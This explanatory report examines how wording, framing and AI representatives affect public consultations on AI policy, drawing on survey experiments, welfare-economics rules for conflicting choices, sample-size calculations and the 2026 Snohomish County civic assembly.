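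The changes in people's own budgets are also hard to interpret. People often give different answers when asked again, and no group filled in the budget twice without going through a process, so some of the change may be random. Random variation should affect all the processes about equally, so it is unlikely to explain the extra 1.5 points of change in direct discussion. But the averages do not show the direction of the changes, so people could have learned something, copied the agents or moved away from them.

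Participants with less cooperative agents more strongly preferred being represented to taking part directly. These agents also had more influence in the simulations, so people may have good reason to ask for one, and those who know how to instruct an agent could gain an advantage over those who don't. Eighty per cent of participants were at least moderately worried about people manipulating the process.

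People with positive attitudes to AI were more satisfied with all three processes. Using AI may also change who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A process can represent each participant accurately but still leave out the views of people who refused to join.

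### Can participants catch the errors?

One safeguard is to let people check what an AI system writes for them. On the Habermolt platform, users can edit their agent's opinions at any time and receive a weekly email that highlights a possible misrepresentation. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform had ever revised an opinion.

Some of those opinions probably needed more attention. Opinions in a discussion were more alike when agents wrote them from stored notes about their users than when agents first interviewed users on the topic (average similarity 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 means identical in meaning). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Low and colleagues had only 33 opinions from interviews, and the users who gave them may have been unusual, but the repeated opening suggests that the language model supplied some of the content.

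People make few changes to what an AI writes for them, even when asked to check it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. One of three AI models from 2025 then wrote another paragraph from the person's rating, notes or full text, and the person was asked to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed 23 per cent of the AI paragraphs, mostly slightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63 per cent of the time.

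A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. The AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Some people may write less forcefully than they feel, and about half of those who preferred the AI text said it expressed their opinion better, so people's own paragraphs are an imperfect standard. But most writers had said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme.

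Röttger and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Warning writers about the distortions had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it.
- Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the added extremity.
- Generating several drafts and selecting the one predicted to distort the writer's position least cut the added extremity by more than half, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI text fell from 58.9 to 48.8 per cent.

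Participants liked the more accurate drafts less, so their approval is a poor test of accuracy. Distortion also fell when the model had more to work with. Across 20 qualities that readers rated, it averaged 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's numerical rating, and 4.8 when it rewrote the writer's own paragraph. An organiser could quote participants' own words wherever possible and ask independent readers to compare each summary with the original interview.

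### Running the same discussion again

AI representatives make presentation effects easier to measure because they can repeat a discussion from the same interviews, whereas people would remember the first one. An organiser could run the discussion 20 times unchanged to see how much the budget varies by chance, then vary the speaking order, the message length, the model or the description of the priorities. If equal access to AI tools received 24 to 26 per cent of the education budget every time, the organiser could be fairly confident that these choices had not decided the result. If its share ranged from 15 to 35 per cent, a single run would be weak evidence of what the participants wanted.

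To measure the influence of the interview itself, researchers need to assign different interviews to real people. Repeating the discussion cannot reveal that influence, and simulated people can react too strongly. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) repeated an experiment on how news stories frame political issues. The stories moved real people's opinions by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. They moved simulated people with ordinary demographic profiles by 0.64 on one model, and the shift was still at least 0.39 in a more elaborate simulation. A developer who tested questions only on simulated people could therefore reject wording that would hardly affect the public.

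## When two presentations give different answers, which should count?

Cookson and colleagues studied two groups in York, one using a spreadsheet and the other a paper form and a video. The groups' answers would have led the health service to opposite choices about screening reminders. The service can choose only one kind of reminder, so someone has to decide how to handle the conflicting answers.

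One option is to trust the answer people give when they are better informed, and another is to trust the answer they give after more reflection. A more cautious approach relies only on judgments that stay the same under every reasonable presentation. The health service could also publish the range of results and leave the choice to an accountable body, such as an elected council.

### More information and more reflection

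When one version gives people a false picture, there is a strong case for using the better-informed answer. The framing effect in the disease problem nearly disappeared when Jou and colleagues explained why saving some patients meant losing others. A health service that had answers from people with and without this explanation would have little reason to use the answers given without it, because those people may not have realised that anyone would die.

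However, adding information often adds emphasis too. The York spreadsheet and video gave people more information about total health but may also have steered their answers, so we can't decide which answers should count just by knowing which group saw more material.

A researcher can show people both answers and ask which one they stand by. When Eriksson and Simpson did this for the ideal gap between rich and poor, only a slim majority preferred the answer in dollars to the one in percentages. Because more than two in five people rejected the dollar answer, a tax designer could hardly treat it as the public's ideal.

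Reflection has similar limits. Discussion can reveal a careless answer, but it also exposes people to new influences. And some people keep both answers after reflecting because they see no conflict between them.

### Equal chances before and after a draw

In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) studied such a case with 702 participants at a Californian university. Participants helped decide which of two poor Kenyan families would receive $10. Each decision involved 20 lottery tickets, one of which would win. A computer had already allocated ten of them, and the participant allocated the other ten.

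When the computer gave, for example, eight tickets to the first family and two to the second, most participants gave two to the first and eight to the second, so that each family had ten. After the draw, the researchers told participants whether the winning ticket was among the ten they had allocated, but not which one it was. If it was among them, the computer's tickets had lost, and participants could reallocate their own ten, which many now split five and five.

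Each decision equalises the families' chances at the time, but the two together do not:

| Participant's tickets (first family / second family) | First family's chance if a computer ticket wins | First family's chance if a participant's ticket wins | First family's overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 2 / 8 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Switch to 5 / 5 | 80% | 50% | 65% |

In the main group, participants revised 68.3 per cent of their choices when they were unexpectedly allowed to. Across four groups, 44.3 per cent of all pairs of choices went from equal overall chances to an even split of the remaining tickets, while 17.2 per cent kept the original equal chances. The pattern persisted among people who had already practised both kinds of decision. Participants also took their choices seriously. In a separate test before the draw, they refused 47 per cent of the researchers' offers to raise the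 prize from $10 to $15 if they moved all their tickets to the family they had given fewer.

People who reverse themselves like this may want equal overall chances but fail to stick to that plan, or they may be consistently following one rule, such as evening things up whenever one of two equally deserving families has been luckier. Andreoni and colleagues ran two tests to distinguish between these explanations.

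The researchers first let 72 people give up the opportunity to revise their choices, which someone who wanted to protect equal overall chances should have done. People gave it up 40.6 per cent of the time and asked to keep it 30.2 per cent of the time, which seems to suggest that they did want to protect equal chances. But those who had earlier switched to an even split at every opportunity gave it up only 17 per cent of the time and asked to keep it more than half the time. Most of the decisions to give it up came from people who rarely revised anything, and they may only have wanted to avoid answering twice.

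In the other test, before the draw, 46 people wrote instructions for what should happen if one of their tickets won. Anyone who wanted equal overall chances should have repeated the original allocation, but 57 per cent of the instructions were to split the tickets evenly.

Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a steady preference for a simple rule. The evidence supports this, but does not show whether people would keep the rule if they understood its overall effect. No participant commented on the tension between their two choices. A researcher could test this by showing participants the table above before they revise their choices. Those who still split the tickets evenly would be knowingly choosing the 65 per cent.

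The same reversal can occur in policy. Before anybody falls ill, it may seem fair to let everyone buy health insurance at a price that reflects their risk. Once some people are ill and cannot afford it, fairness seems to require banning insurers from charging them more. But if healthy people expect the ban, some will wait until they are ill to buy insurance. People who support both policies are not confused, and their later answer should not count for more just because they know more by then. A public body would learn more by asking about the whole sequence, including who pays when people wait.

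### Judgments that survive every presentation

Douglas Bernheim, one of the researchers on the lottery experiment, had earlier helped develop a general rule for conflicting choices. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) counts one option as better for a person than another only if that person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choice changes with the presentation, neither option counts as better. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule that never overrules a person's choices settles fewer comparisons.

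To apply the rule, an analyst must decide what is only presentation. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the decision. A car's colour would, so it is part of the option, but an arbitrary number that someone sees just before choosing is only presentation. By this test, the cause of a health gap is part of what people are judging, because it would be the same if a minister decided instead. The words "receive" and "not receive" are two presentations of the same rule for allocating hearts.

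Under this approach, one bad presentation can cancel many good ones. Someone who chooses the same programme under nine clear descriptions and a different one under a confusing tenth has no unambiguous preference. Adding a presentation can reduce the number of unambiguous preferences but never increase it, so an opponent of a policy could eliminate those in its favour by testing ever stranger descriptions. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow analysts to exclude choices that people made when confused or manipulated, but want them to state and justify each exclusion. Analysts still have to judge which answers are well informed, but other people can check their reasons.

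The rule also leaves out people's reasons for their choices, so it treats a lottery participant who believes in evening things up the same as one who misread the screen. Bernheim and Rangel designed it to evaluate a person's own welfare, so applying it to judgments about other people extends it beyond its original purpose. In a later paper, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim says he no longer holds all of his earlier positions.

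Even so, the idea is useful for the York results if applied loosely to groups. The median answers imply that a small health gain for the poorest fifth counts 2.6 times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth under one presentation, and 7.0 times as much under the other. A policy that is worthwhile at a weight of 2 therefore has the median respondent's support under both presentations, but the targeted reminder does not.

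### From two percentages to a range

Researchers can check whether a person answers consistently only if that person answers under every presentation, but most surveys show each person only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, explain what researchers can learn by comparing two groups that saw different presentations.

Suppose 40 per cent of people choose option A when the wording discourages it, and 70 per cent choose it when the wording favours it. Anyone who picks A when the wording discourages it would presumably also pick it when the wording favours it, so 40 per cent choose A either way. Similarly, the 30 per cent who pick B when the wording favours A choose B either way. The other 30 per cent choose A only when the wording favours it.

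If p is the share who choose A when the wording discourages it and q is the share who choose A when the wording favours it, then

A's share among consistent people = p / (p + 1 − q)

Here that is 0.40 / 0.70, or 57 per cent. The answers do not show what the remaining 30 per cent prefer. Overall support for A could be anywhere from 40 per cent, if they all prefer B, to 70 per cent, if they all prefer A, so the survey has not established whether A has a majority.

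Which result to report depends partly on whether people whose answers follow the wording have a view of their own. If they don't, 57 per cent is the figure for everyone who has a view. If they do, but the wording hides it, the range of 40 to 70 per cent is the safer result.

Averaging the results from the two versions does not solve the problem. Goldin and Reck point out that an average pulls the result towards 50 per cent, because it counts half of the people who follow the wording as supporters. This matters when a proposal needs a large majority. If 70 per cent support it under one wording and 85 per cent under the other, the average of 77.5 per cent falls below an 80 per cent threshold. Among people who would give the same answer under both wordings, support is about 82 per cent, which passes.

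Researchers can narrow the range if they know more about the respondents. In this invented example, half of the people use AI at work:

| Group | Choose A, discouraging wording | Choose A, favourable wording | Consistent | A's share among consistent people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work | 48% | 88% | 60% | 80% |
| Do not | 32% | 52% | 80% | 40% |
| Everybody | 40% | 70% | 70% | 57% |

If the people in each group who follow the wording have the same preferences as the consistent people, support is 80 per cent in the half who use AI at work and 40 per cent in the other half, or 60 per cent overall. The simple calculation gives 57 per cent because people who use AI at work are less likely to be consistent and so get too little weight.

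People whose answers change with the presentation can easily have different preferences from people whose answers stay the same. Goldin and Reck studied a company pension scheme in which some employees had to opt in and others had to opt out. The employees most influenced by the default were also more likely to want a pension, so counting only those who would choose the same under either default would have understated the scheme's popularity. Researchers can also vary how susceptible people are to the wording, for instance by giving half of them less time, and see whose answers come to depend on it more.

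### When the calculation fails

The 57 per cent figure depends on four assumptions:

- The two versions differ only in presentation. If one adds a fact or a new moral consideration, people may have good reason to change their preference.
- Chance determines who sees which version. Otherwise, the groups may have disagreed from the start.
- People who answer consistently are reporting what they prefer. If both versions hide the same cost, people can make the same mistake twice.
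- The wording moves everyone it affects in the same direction.

The last assumption fails if some people react against the wording, perhaps because they resent an obvious push. Suppose 10 per cent choose A only when the wording discourages it. For the results to remain 40 and 70 per cent, 30 per cent must choose A either way, 20 per cent must choose B either way and 40 per cent must follow the wording. A's share among consistent people is now 60 per cent, and its overall support could be from 30 to 80 per cent.

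If nobody knows how many people react against the wording, the range widens to between 10 and 100 per cent. The range can include a majority for the option that lost under both wordings. Suppose A wins 55 per cent under one wording and 60 per cent under the other. This could happen if 45 per cent always choose A, 30 per cent always choose B, 15 per cent choose whichever option the wording favours and 10 per cent choose the opposite. If everyone in the last two groups really prefers B, then 55 per cent of people prefer B.

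Random error causes a similar problem. If 70 per cent of people prefer A, everyone misreports their preference 15 per cent of the time and the wording has no effect, both versions will show 64 per cent support. The calculation will then treat everyone as consistent and put support at 64 per cent. Matching results therefore suggest that the wording did not matter much, but both can still be wrong.

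### What to build into a public input process

None of these methods can help an organiser who has tried only one presentation, as was the case in the reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's processes. The main checks are simple to add to a survey:

- **Vary the wording, order and display at random.** The organiser should report each version separately, because an average can hide a large difference. Wording can affect more than the overall level of support. Bloem and Rahman (2024), in *What I Say Depends on How You Ask*, found that the framing of statements could even reverse the relationship between people's attitudes and their other characteristics.
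- **Offer an "equal" option.** People who value both groups equally then don't have to break a tie, though the organiser should also ask what they mean by "equal".
- **Repeat some questions after a week or two.** This shows how much answers change when the wording stays the same, which helps to separate presentation effects from random error.
- **Use two forms of answer.** If people choose one project but value both equally in a matching task, the organiser should report both results.
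- **Publish the materials.** Outsiders can then look for slants in the briefings, questions, videos and instructions to facilitators, and test them on other people.

An organiser can sometimes test several features without recruiting more people. If 780 people each see one of two wordings, one of two orders and one of two displays, there are eight versions, but about 390 people see each wording, each order and each display. The organiser would need about four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size between the wording's effect in one display and its effect in the other.

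### How many people a wording test needs

Researchers often want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two equal groups, the approximate number of people needed in each is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who choose an option under each wording. For a rise from 50 to 60 per cent, this gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives the figures below.

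| Change in support | People needed per version |
|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1,565 |
| 50% to 60% | 388 |
| 50% to 70% | 93 |
| 50% to 90% | 20 |

A survey of about 1,000 people, like those the AI companies ran, is large enough to detect a ten-point effect on a question that everybody answers. An assembly of 40, with 20 people per version, would have only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent. It could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 50 to 90 per cent.

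Discussion makes the problem worse because people at the same table influence each other. If each table receives only one version of a briefing, 40 people at five tables provide something closer to five independent results than to 40. Asking each person to answer both versions would require fewer people, but the first answer may influence the second.

### The Snohomish County assembly

In spring 2026, a civic assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends deciding how the county government should use AI. Civic Genius, part of the non-profit National Civic League, ran it. Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, a sponsored column, reports that the organisers mailed 15,000 letters and assembled a group of 40 residents. Thirty-two came on the first day and 29 helped write the final recommendations. Each was offered $500.

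According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), members heard from experts, discussed the issues in small groups and wrote their own proposals. They then voted anonymously on their phones, and a proposal needed 80 per cent support to pass. Thirty-five passed, including proposals that humans should always make final decisions and that the county should tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system.

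One proposal, that AI should help the county's employees but not be used for "replacing an entire department" or a whole type of job, failed with 79 per cent of the vote. If all 29 members took part, that was 23 votes, one short of passing, and a small change in wording could plausibly have moved one person. "Replacing an entire department" sounds drastic, while a version about keeping staff whose work AI could do more cheaply would have drawn attention to the cost. One member told KNKX that members debated this proposal a lot, partly because of the expense of paying for both the staff and the AI.

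Other proposals passed by wider margins. Greene Barrett reports that one received every vote and seven others more than 95 per cent, so at least five members would have had to change sides to defeat any of them. High thresholds protect a result against small presentation effects, but not against wording that omits a drawback from what every voter sees. The unanimous proposal, that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, is hard to oppose and does not specify how to weigh accuracy against cost.

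Several parts of the process could have influenced members:

- **The question.** The announcement in National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* was about how AI could make services "more effective and efficient". This takes some use of AI for granted, although some members wanted none.
- **The agenda.** One member complained that facilitators were dismissive of environmental concerns. The organisers said they had to focus on what the county controls, and later agreed to include members' environmental proposals in an appendix.
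- **The exercises.** Members acted out a call in which an AI phone operator failed to grasp that someone was having a heart attack. They might have felt differently after a scene in which AI translation helped a caller who spoke little English.
- **The vote.** Members could see the count change as votes came in, so early votes may have influenced later ones even though nobody knew who had cast them.

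There is no evidence that any of these changed the outcome, and 29 people were too few for the organisers to test this by splitting the assembly in half. But a small group has time to do things that a survey cannot.

When the vote on a proposal is close, members could compare opposing versions of it, discuss why they feel different and vote on both. If the staffing proposal had passed in one form and failed in the other, the report could have explained which consideration divided people. Members could also turn vague principles into measurable choices. They debated whether the county should stop using a system when its error rate exceeds 15 per cent or 5 per cent. With estimates of how many useful systems each limit would rule out, and who relies on them, they could have debated a real trade-off. Hiding the count until voting closes and holding a second vote a few weeks later would take little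 effort.

The organisers could then test the wording in a larger survey, sending two versions of the closest proposals to other residents at random. If they mailed 15,000 letters again, a response rate of 5.2 per cent would provide the 780 people needed to detect a ten-point difference. The respondents might not represent the county, but the comparison would still be fair as long as both versions drew similar people. The assembly could consider the results before its final vote.

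The decision belongs to the county council. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that the council agreed beforehand to receive and respond to the proposals, and that it received the final report on 8 July 2026. Councillors can be voted out, so they are a suitable body to choose when public judgments conflict. But if results vary widely between wordings, councillors can pick whichever figure suits them. To guard against this, they could announce in advance what they would do if support held up under every wording and what they would do if it did not, and give reasons for any choice the results leave open.

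They would also need the percentages themselves. The assembly's report labelled proposals "broad support" if they won between 50 and 80 per cent of the vote. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*, used the same phrase for the 35 proposals that had passed.
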